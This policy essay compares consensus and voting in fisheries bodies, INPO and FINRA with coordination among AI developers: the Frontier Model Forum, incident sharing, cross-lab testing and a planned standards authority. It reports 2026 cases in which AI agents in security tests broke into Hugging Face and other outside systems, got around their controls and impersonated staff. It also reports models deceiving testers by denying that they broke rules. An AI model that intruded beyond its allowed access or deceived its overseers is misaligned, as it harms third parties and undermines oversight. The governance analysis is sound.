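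The same consensus rule preserved the overall krill limit and ended CM 51-07. Raising the limit requires every member's consent, which Norway failed to get in 2026. CM 51-07 had an expiry date, so keeping it also required every member's consent. A safety body that adopts temporary testing rules by consensus lets any member end them by not agreeing to renew them. If it wants the rules to last, it can keep them in force until members agree on a replacement.

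In 2025, the krill fleet reached the overall limit and, for the first time, had to stop fishing before the season ended. WWF-Australia (2025) attributes this to the lapse of CM 51-07. But the fleet had also grown considerably, and annual catches had risen from about 126,000 tonnes in 2009, so the lapse may not be the only cause.

At the meeting that October, consensus still worked for matters on which no member had much to lose. Members again failed to agree on krill rules or protected areas, but Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reports that they renewed dozens of other measures and adopted a new one against illegal fishing, which allows fishing boats to transfer cargo only to or from vessels on an official list.

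The October 2026 meeting ended similarly on the disputed questions. China and Russia blocked a proposal by Argentina and Chile to protect 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*. China proposed a protected area elsewhere, and also proposed limiting the size and duration of protected areas and allowing some fishing in them. The krill fleet had again reached its catch limit in August. Many members agreed to continue talks on the Peninsula between meetings, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*.

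Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами* reports that Russian fisheries scientists defend their country's position by saying that the proposed krill rules rest on untested hypotheses and that countries often use conservation as a pretext for closing fishing grounds. But Aker BioMarine, a krill company, says in *CCAMLR 2025 a foundation built for Antarctic protection* (2025) that it supports the Peninsula proposal, which would close nearly 70% of the area where it operates. Because governments hold the vetoes, a company's support for a restriction cannot overcome another country's objection, even if its own government votes in favour.

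### Fisheries that vote and let members opt out

A majority could have adopted the Peninsula proposal but might not have been able to enforce it. China's fleet took 37% of the krill catch in 2025. CCAMLR's convention also lets a member opt out of a measure by declaring within 90 days that it cannot accept it. Members therefore have both a veto and an opt-out, although the opt-out alone would protect them from new duties.

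Other fisheries bodies rely more on voting and opt-outs. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization can set catch limits by vote, but a member that objects in time is not bound by them. In 1995 the organization allotted the European Union 3,400 tonnes of a 27,000-tonne limit on Greenland halibut. The EU objected and set itself a quota of about 18,600 tonnes. Canada then seized a Spanish trawler in international waters, and the two sides had to negotiate a settlement.

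The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation limits when members can opt out, to prevent this kind of dispute. If consensus fails, three-quarters of the members voting can adopt a measure. A member may object only if the measure discriminates against it unjustifiably or conflicts with the organisation's treaty. The objecting member must also adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect, and a review panel examines the objection. A testing body could let a firm use a different test if an outside panel agreed it was equally demanding.

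Opt-outs do more damage in a fishery than they would in shared testing. If most boats leave fish in the sea, an objector's boats can catch them and undo the measure. A firm that refuses to test its product does not undo the tests other firms have done, though it can still harm those firms by damaging the industry's reputation.

### Nuclear inspections without a members' vote

US nuclear operators took a different approach after Three Mile Island. One of their leaders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that in April and May 1979 many in the industry realized they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose staff inspect plants with help from employees of other utilities.

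INPO's board consists of chief executives and other senior managers from the industry. Members help develop its standards, but according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, "INPO decides". James Ellis, a former president of INPO, lists independence from its board, its members and the regulator among the reasons it works. The owners can therefore influence INPO's policies and budget, but the plant under inspection cannot veto its own grade. INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months when the oil spill commission studied it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

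INPO gives each plant a confidential numerical grade. At a closed session, it shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how INPO became a powerful force for change. The title refers to the industry's belief that a disaster at one plant would harm every operator. Some of Ostrom's critics had similarly argued that her successful village cases depended less on particular rules than on people being vulnerable to each other's actions.

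The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, reinforced this dependence by making all operators share the cost if an accident at one plant causes damage beyond that plant's own insurance. Ellis also lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds plants accountable. A better grade could thus bring a plant lower insurance rates, the kind of private reward that Olson thought large groups needed.

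Operators also needed a better way to learn from each other's mishaps. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there had not heard about the earlier event and made the same mistake, and the reactor core partly melted. Ellis told the oil spill commission that poor sharing of operating experience was one reason for founding INPO, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

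INPO's staff collect reports of such events, select the important ones and send other plants recommendations based on them. Members do not vote on each warning, so one utility can't keep it from the others. During later inspections, staff check whether plants have acted on the recommendations, which means a plant can't simply ignore them.

### What INPO could not do alone

INPO's inspectors found serious problems at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but could not make its owner fix them. In December 1984 they reported "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. A year later they found performance still declining. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

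The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, more than two years after INPO's first warning in this sequence. Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, later admitted that reorganising its management in response to criticism from INPO and the NRC had failed to change attitudes there. Zack Pate, INPO's president, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

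Peach Bottom shows the advantage of letting staff reach findings without members' consent. The company could not veto INPO's critical reports. If INPO had needed a unanimous vote to criticise a member, it might not have put the problem on record. The case also shows the limits of peer pressure, because INPO diagnosed the trouble early but only the regulator could close the plant.

The threat of regulation also gave utilities a reason to support INPO. In the early 1980s, while they were building it up, the NRC considered stricter rules on how they organised and managed their plants. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* describes self-policing as a supplement to strong government regulation and notes that operators cannot run their plants without government permission. However, *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by the watchdog group POGO, accuses the NRC of giving in to the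 industry and quotes an NRC official who made the same complaint in 1987. An effective private inspector can make it easier for a regulator to do less, even though the inspector relies on the regulator's power.

The utilities' lack of competition helped too. Most had a monopoly in their own area and charged prices set by state regulators, so a utility could help a neighbour run its plant better without losing customers. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, oil companies face stronger antitrust concerns than regulated utilities and worry more about revealing trade secrets. The nuclear industry was also unusually small and uniform, with 26 utilities running fairly similar technology.

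Some US states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. *Economic Deregulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (Jackson, 1997), a speech to a nuclear insurer by the NRC's chair at the time, discussed how to ensure nuclear safety under these changes. INPO continued its inspections, so it could survive some competition among its members. But by then it had nearly two decades of experience, an established staff and a regulator that could still shut plants down. A new body of direct competitors would start without the experience or staff, and would have a regulator only if the law supplied one.

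Such a body could still copy INPO's separation of powers, in which members approve general standards and permanent staff decide the findings on each firm. It would need to be more careful than INPO with rankings, because a developer could quietly warn customers away from a low-ranked rival, whereas a utility executive could not take a distant plant's customers. The staff could show each firm only how it compares with the average, as the airlines' data programme does, and give the full ranking to a regulator or an outside board.

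## The Frontier Model Forum and incident sharing among AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum is made up of direct competitors and has taken on much less than INPO did. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum exists to identify good safety practices, advance research, and help companies, governments and researchers exchange information about the most advanced AI models. It has no mandate to inspect or grade its members.

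### Who decides

The Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024 shows one class of voting members, each of which appoints one director, according to a copy on Siviq, a website that republishes such records. The board does not need the members' approval for any of its decisions, but it has little real independence from them because the firms appoint their own employees, most of whom work in policy or public affairs.

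The return reports five voting directors. Four came from member firms, and the fifth was probably Chris Meserole, the paid executive director, whom the return also marks as a director. If so, he could have broken a tie among the four firms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one from each member firm, but not Meserole. If only those six have votes, a majority rule and a two-thirds rule both require four votes when all take part, so any three firms can block a decision. Two firms could block one under a three-quarters rule, and a single firm could under unanimity.

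None of these documents gives the board's voting threshold, and the Forum does not appear to have published its bylaws. The Forum is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets a majority of the directors present at a meeting act for the board unless the charter or bylaws require more. Nothing the Forum has published shows that its charter or bylaws require unanimity.

Members' fees fund the Forum. It took in $2 million in its first year and $3 million in the next, which is consistent with equal fees of $500,000 from four firms and then from six. If the fees are equal, no firm subsidizes the others, whereas in Olson's theory the largest member does. But any of the six firms could still threaten to leave, which would cut the budget by a sixth.

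### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The Forum had been responsible for setting up such an exchange since its launch 20 months earlier. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' experts and lawyers to settle what the firms would share and what legal protection they needed.

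Sharing is voluntary, and at this stage only member firms can take part. The agreement covers three kinds of information.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways to get around a model's safeguards or corrupt the data it learns from |
| Threats | People who try to steal or manipulate a model, and the signs of their attacks |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own |

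The Forum has not published the text of the agreement. Every member signed it, but that doesn't show how the Forum votes, because a contract binds only the firms that sign it. Sharing is voluntary, so each firm presumably decides whether to submit its own reports, which would not in itself let it veto another firm's. The Forum has not made clear whether a firm named in another firm's report can stop it from being shared, or whether a firm that contributes nothing can still read what the others send.

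The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for recipients of a report, such as strengthening safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. This limit should reassure a firm that worries about helping its rivals build better products, but it would be hard to enforce. An explanation of why a model ignores instructions can help a rival make its own model both safer and more useful to customers, and other firms can't easily see which purpose the rival used it for.

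The categories also cover attacks by outsiders better than developers' own mistakes. Suppose a contractor accidentally leaves a test environment connected to the internet. The mistake is neither a flaw in a model nor an attempt to manipulate one. The developer could report a capability of concern if the model then breaks into another company's systems, but if the model does nothing, the near miss may fall outside the agreement.

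### What members have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported on the first year of information sharing among its members. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The sharing had also helped the Forum develop guidance and test data for handling requests that could serve either honest research or an attack.

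The Forum did not say how many reports there were or which firms had contributed, so one firm might have supplied nearly all of them. It also didn't describe any particular warning or what a recipient did about it. The update is therefore evidence that members use the channel, but not of how much of what they know they share through it.

The Forum also planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The pilot would let more firms receive warnings without giving them a seat on the board, so existing members would keep their share of the votes. Outsiders could try the exchange before paying fees. Full membership requires the resources to build or deploy frontier models, a track record of safety and a clear intention to contribute. In May 2026 the Forum was still working on the expansion.

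In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

Sharing is easy under these conditions because a developer that reports a copying attempt admits no fault, and every recipient wants the copying to stop. The report named only three of the six members, so the exchange may not have needed all of them. The exchange does not show that a developer would be as quick to tell its rivals about a failure in its own laboratory.

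### Deciding in advance who may see what

In March 2025 the Forum proposed three reporting tiers for sorting information, before any dispute arises, from tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. Developers would publish some information, share some only within networks of trusted experts, and keep the rest private. For example, a developer might publish the purpose of a test, show the questions to vetted biologists, and keep the most dangerous answers to itself.

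Tiers that sort results by type leave developers less discretion than the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels are chosen case by case. A developer that has agreed to show outside experts a certain type of result can't easily withhold an embarrassing one. But the Forum describes the tiers as its members' preliminary thinking, and they cover test results, not incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief directly addresses incidents and separates three activities that people often confuse. If a developer finds that one of its agents has broken into another company's systems, incident response means shutting the agent down and repairing the damage. Incident reporting means notifying a government authority, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing means telling other developers what went wrong so that they can check their own systems.

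The Forum wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly and to leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions would bury serious reports among trivial ones, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable accounts. It also warns that firms will tell each other less about problems if doing so can trigger a duty to report them to a regulator.

The companies that fund the Forum would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of what must be reported. Pilots' reluctance to report gives the argument about near misses some support, but NASA protects pilots who report and still opens its database to everyone. A channel limited to six companies offers the same protection but gives the public much less information.

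### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Within weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed other cases in which their models reached real systems during security tests. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Hamit's news report *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). A dash means these accounts give no date.

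| Developer and organisation affected | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, two of the three reached | 30 July |
| OpenAI, a real website | — | — | — | 4 August |
| Meta, an unnamed company | — | After notice from the testing firm | — | 5 August |

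Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. It published a warning on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. As Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day but did not yet know its own agents were behind the attack. It realised this on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

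Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted it to search its own records, which it began doing two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's systems. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the access.

Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, so at least one affected organisation went roughly three to four months without a warning. For most of that time, Anthropic had not identified the incidents. Once it had, it took three days to notify the organisations and six to publish. A joint body that let a firm share reports without anyone's permission would therefore have saved at most a few days.

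OpenAI had warning signs before the intrusion. By 26 May, agents in its research environment had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this activity around that time. More alarms followed in late June and early July. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how the agents were working together, and OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, four days before the intrusion began. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

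Those signals are the strongest argument in these cases for sharing near misses. If OpenAI had told the other members in late May that its agents were getting around their controls, Anthropic might have started its review eight weeks earlier. That would have been too late for Anthropic's first incidents but perhaps in time to prevent later ones. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise what it had seen. To get such warnings, a body has to help its members monitor their own tests and persuade them to share what they find.

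It is not publicly known whether any of these reports passed through the Forum. Anthropic's post doesn't mention it, and exchanges between members are confidential. Members may have warned each other privately before or after the public announcements, but the published dates make sense without such a warning, since Anthropic was reacting to a public disclosure and Meta heard from its testing firm.

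Hugging Face was the first organisation to detect the July intrusion and publish a warning, but it was not a member of the Forum and had no access to a members-only channel. Its public post reached every developer at once. This worked because Hugging Face had no embarrassing conduct to hide and could describe the attack without giving the next attacker much help. A company with more to lose might have needed a confidential channel that accepts reports from non-members.

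Independent evaluators are also starting to examine more than one developer. OpenAI announced in an update to its 21 July notice (OpenAI, 2026) that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a research group, were assessing its models' behaviour. Anthropic was discussing a similar review with METR. An evaluator with access to both companies' records can notice a common cause without either company seeing the other's records, much as INPO's staff can across nuclear plants.

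Outsiders found some of the later cases before any developer announced them. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that on 28 September Transluce, another AI evaluator, told the Canadian government that AI agents had tried and failed to break into the national archives' website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce thought the agents behaved like OpenAI's but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

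The public record therefore understates the number of incidents by an unknown amount. It includes those that developers found and chose to disclose, plus some that left traces an outsider could find. The short gaps between discovery and publication in the table offer limited reassurance, because an incident that a company discovered and kept quiet would not appear there.

### Several developers, one testing firm

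All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The cases that OpenAI and Meta disclosed on 4 and 5 August also involved Irregular. The Hugging Face intrusion began in OpenAI's own research environment and did not involve Irregular.

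The Irregular cases were closely related. In one of Anthropic's incidents and in the one OpenAI disclosed on 4 August, the model attacked a real website that had the same name as an imaginary target. Irregular described Meta's case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026). Irregular also said that no issues remained open and that it was writing a paper on how to run such tests securely.

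A developer that finds an unexpected internet connection in one test is likely to blame its own settings. If three developers report the same thing and all name the same contractor, the cause is much easier to see. Sharing reports can also help each developer learn of the fault sooner. If each of the three has an independent 30% chance of noticing the fault in any month, a developer working alone would take 3.3 months on average to find it. If the first to notice tells the other two, all three will know after 1.5 months on average.

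In practice, the contractor linked the developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular later told Meta about its case. This required no vote and no joint body. But a testing firm that finds such a fault has reasons not to warn its other clients, because each warning reveals its own mistake to a client and it may owe the first client confidentiality. Members of a joint body could use their contracts to require any shared testing firm to warn all its clients about a fault within a fixed time, without naming the client where it first appeared.

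If a charter instead required the consent of every company named in a report, the testing firm could delay a warning its other clients needed by withholding consent. A developer that had recently used the same firm might also prefer to finish its own investigation before the warning went out.

Problems with secure testing continued after the summer and involved other contractors. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during a safety evaluation involving a different company, Trajectory Labs. The agents accessed no private data. Here too, the targeted organisation issued a public warning itself.

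### When the law requires a report

On 30 July 2026, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the White House to have independent auditors investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Among other things, the groups wanted to know whether existing reporting mechanisms were adequate, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. Under a voluntary agreement, a company decides whether to tell outsiders about an incident, whereas compulsory reporting requires it to disclose the incidents it covers.

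Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The European Union's AI Act has, since August 2025, required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

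These duties may still not cover events like those in July. Most of the California definition concerns death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and none of the developers reported any. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's case might qualify, but Anthropic's cases fit poorly because its models were following instructions in an environment they had been told was a simulation.

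A report to a government also doesn't automatically reach other developers. California's office only has to publish anonymous, aggregated summaries once a year, starting in 2027. That would have been far too slow for a developer using the same test environment as Anthropic in July. A regulator that receives an urgent report would need the power and staff to warn other companies within days.

Compulsory reporting could nevertheless make voluntary sharing easier. When a firm tells its rivals about an incident, part of its loss comes from legal and public attention. If it must notify the authorities anyway, it suffers some of that loss whether or not it tells its rivals. In the earlier game with six firms, each firm lost 5 units by disclosing, and a contributors-only pool needed four firms to start. If compulsory reporting had already caused 3 of those 5 units of loss, three firms would be enough.

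The Forum's worry about mixing voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting applies mainly to incidents near the legal threshold. A developer that is unsure whether an event counts may avoid discussing it with other members because the discussion could later be used to prove that it knew about the event. Lawmakers could keep the duty to report serious incidents but specify that sharing a report with a joint body does not start the reporting deadline or count as an admission. Members could still keep near misses to themselves, but their rivals could not vote to stop them from reporting a serious incident to the authorities.

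## Shared tests and audits among AI developers

A firm can usually warn its rivals about an incident on its own. Shared testing takes more agreement, because someone has to choose the test, run it, judge the result and decide what to publish. A developer that can veto any of these steps can avoid an unfavorable finding.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and many technology companies take part in benchmarks run by MLCommons, a non-profit consortium. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards authority. Under an accord with the White House, six companies have each promised to hire an outside auditor.

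| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who runs it | Who judges the result | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The testing company | The testing company | The testing company | The testing company |
| MLCommons' speed tests | Members together | The company under test | Other companies that entered | The consortium, unless the company withdraws |
| Planned standards authority | The authority | Undecided | Probably certified auditors | Not yet known |
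| White House accord | Each developer and its auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Depends on the contract |

The 2025 tests needed the consent of only two companies, and an audit under the accord needs only a developer and its auditor. A consortium or an authority also needs a decision rule.

### Two developers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each company posted its findings on its own blog on 27 August (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Crouse, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

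OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to their models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. According to Dataconomy, they also relaxed some safeguards for the tests and did not test GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it. Each company chose what to test for. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help people misuse a model. OpenAI's tests included invented facts and jailbreaks.

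Neither company's models did clearly better. The two Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions they could not answer reliably, whereas o3 and o4-mini tried to answer far more often and made up more facts, according to AI News' *OpenAI and Anthropic share models for joint AI safety testing*. Mint reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

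The choice of measure can determine which model looks better. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions, answers 20 correctly and gets 10 wrong, while another refuses 10, answers 50 correctly and gets 40 wrong. The first model makes a quarter as many errors, but the second gives more than twice as many correct answers. A tester that chooses the measure after seeing the results can favour its own product without reporting anything false.

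OpenAI called its exercise with Anthropic the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*. Researchers at both companies wanted to repeat it with more models and more developers. But access depended on each company's continuing consent. In late July 2025, about a month before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because it believed OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but a voluntary exercise does not oblige a company to make that exception.

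### The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed

A binding contract could give testers firmer rights. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to signing one in 2026, according to The Information's September article *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

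There is no public evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the cross-testing deal. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* cites an insider who said it was unclear whether they had concluded it before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. Mint reports that negotiations are still under way, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, notes that the terms could change. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeats a claim from The AI Daily Brief that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. These accounts all seem to come from the same original report, so they don't confirm each other, and the claim that the deal collapsed is third-hand.

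The proposed terms would have left a serious gap by excluding unreleased models. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to the legal risks of coordination. Anthropic would have had no right to test that model under the proposed terms.

The promise not to keep data guards against distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. But a tester that deletes the answers may be unable to prove a failure that the other company disputes. An outside organisation could hold a sealed copy of the test records and open it only if the companies disagree about a result.

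Lawyers may also object to mutual testing because of liability. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme in September, said a company that released a model despite a rival's warning would face enormous liability. Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable because only the companies that agree to it create a written record of known risks.

Suppose a developer thinks a model has an 8% chance of causing an accident and could remove the risk by delaying release, which would lose it 10 units. It would lose 50 units in an accident if nobody had warned it, but 150 if a rival's test had. Without a warning, the expected loss from release is 4 units, so the developer releases the model. With a warning, the expected loss is 12 units, so the developer delays and loses 10. The warning prevents a possible accident but leaves the developer 6 units worse off. The developer therefore has a reason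 to refuse the test, even though the public may gain much more than 6 units from it. A law requiring every developer to accept outside testing would remove the option to refuse.

### Benchmarks organised by a consortium

MLCommons is best known for MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its members agree on the tasks and rules in working groups, and each company then runs the tests on its own equipment. Before publication, entrants can inspect each other's results and object to them. A company can withdraw its own entry at this stage, but it has no general right to stop anyone else's from being published.

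This arrangement lets rivals check each other's work, but none of them can veto the whole round. It suits speed tests because companies can repeat a disputed measurement, but judging whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous leaves more room for disagreement.

In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories. Software scores the answers, and each system gets a grade from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret, so developers can't simply train their models to pass. Every system gets the same prompts and scoring, which makes the results easier to compare than if each company wrote its own tests.

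The working group still has to decide what counts as good. Most AILuminate grades compare a system with reference models. In the original version, a system was "good" if it gave between half and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference, and "fair" if it gave between 1.5 and three times as many. A chatbot that gives unacceptable answers 2.5% of the time would be good if the reference rate were 2%, but only fair if the group adopted a better reference with a rate of 1%. A member that wants lenient grades can therefore argue for a weak reference instead of openly opposing a strict standard.

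A developer's right to withhold its own grade may matter less than it seems. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can reveal a bad result. Suppose five developers take a test and each gets a different grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). If none of them publishes, customers assume that each has the average grade of 3, so the developers with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing. The average among the silent developers then falls to 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The developer with a 2 does the same, and customers can infer that the only one still silent has the worst grade.

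The argument depends on customers knowing who took the test. Suppose five other developers haven't taken it, their models would also average 3, and customers can't tell them apart from developers that are hiding a result. If the developers with a 1 and a 2 stay silent, the average across the seven silent developers is about 2.6, so both do better by saying nothing. A consortium could let developers withhold their grades and still publish a list of everyone it tested.

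### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed an organisation, funded mainly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

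The companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. This account came from unnamed people familiar with the plan and does not establish that the body was set up.

李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the AI safety authority Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. A working group had discussed possible leaders and scientific advisers but had not approached all of them, and it had not settled whether the authority would test models itself. The Center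 for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, though some members of the working group doubted that the center had enough resources.

The three companies first wanted a body with government backing. The White House considered one and drafted an executive order. According to 李, the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support within the administration. Both could be true, since the objections may have reduced that support.

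The White House then told the three companies to reach a consensus on standards within the industry before the government went further. If that means agreement among the three founders, Meta and Nvidia cannot prevent it. If it means agreement across the whole industry, either of them could delay a government role by continuing to object, even without joining the authority.

The published accounts of the plan don't include a voting rule. With three founders and one vote each, a majority rule would let any two set a standard that the third opposes, while a unanimity rule would let any founder block the other two. All three compete directly, so two of them might favour tests that suit their own models. Giving some votes to independent directors would make this harder without the need for a veto.

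Membership is another open question. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first evaluations, but the authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Since the authority would set that threshold, its founders might decide which of their competitors have to pay for testing. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

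His complaint has some economic basis even if the tests are fair. Suppose an evaluation costs 5 units whatever the size of the developer. A company that expects to earn 500 units from a model spends 1% of that revenue on the evaluation, while one that expects to earn 20 spends 25%. The authority could charge according to revenue or test small developers' models for free. It could also give outsiders a say over the threshold without giving any of them a veto over the tests.

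### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

The three companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA took its present form in 2007, but Congress has allowed brokers' associations to regulate their members under federal supervision since 1938.

FINRA's board normally has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, so the largest firms cannot take all seven. If every seat is full and everyone votes, a majority requires 12 votes, two more than the industry governors have. The Frontier Model Forum's board, by contrast, consists mainly or entirely of employees of its member companies.

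Legal backing matters at least as much as who sits on the board. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so a firm that loses a vote can't escape a rule by leaving. FINRA can fine firms or bar people from the business. It also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, which must approve most changes to its rules and can overturn its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC could review the decision.

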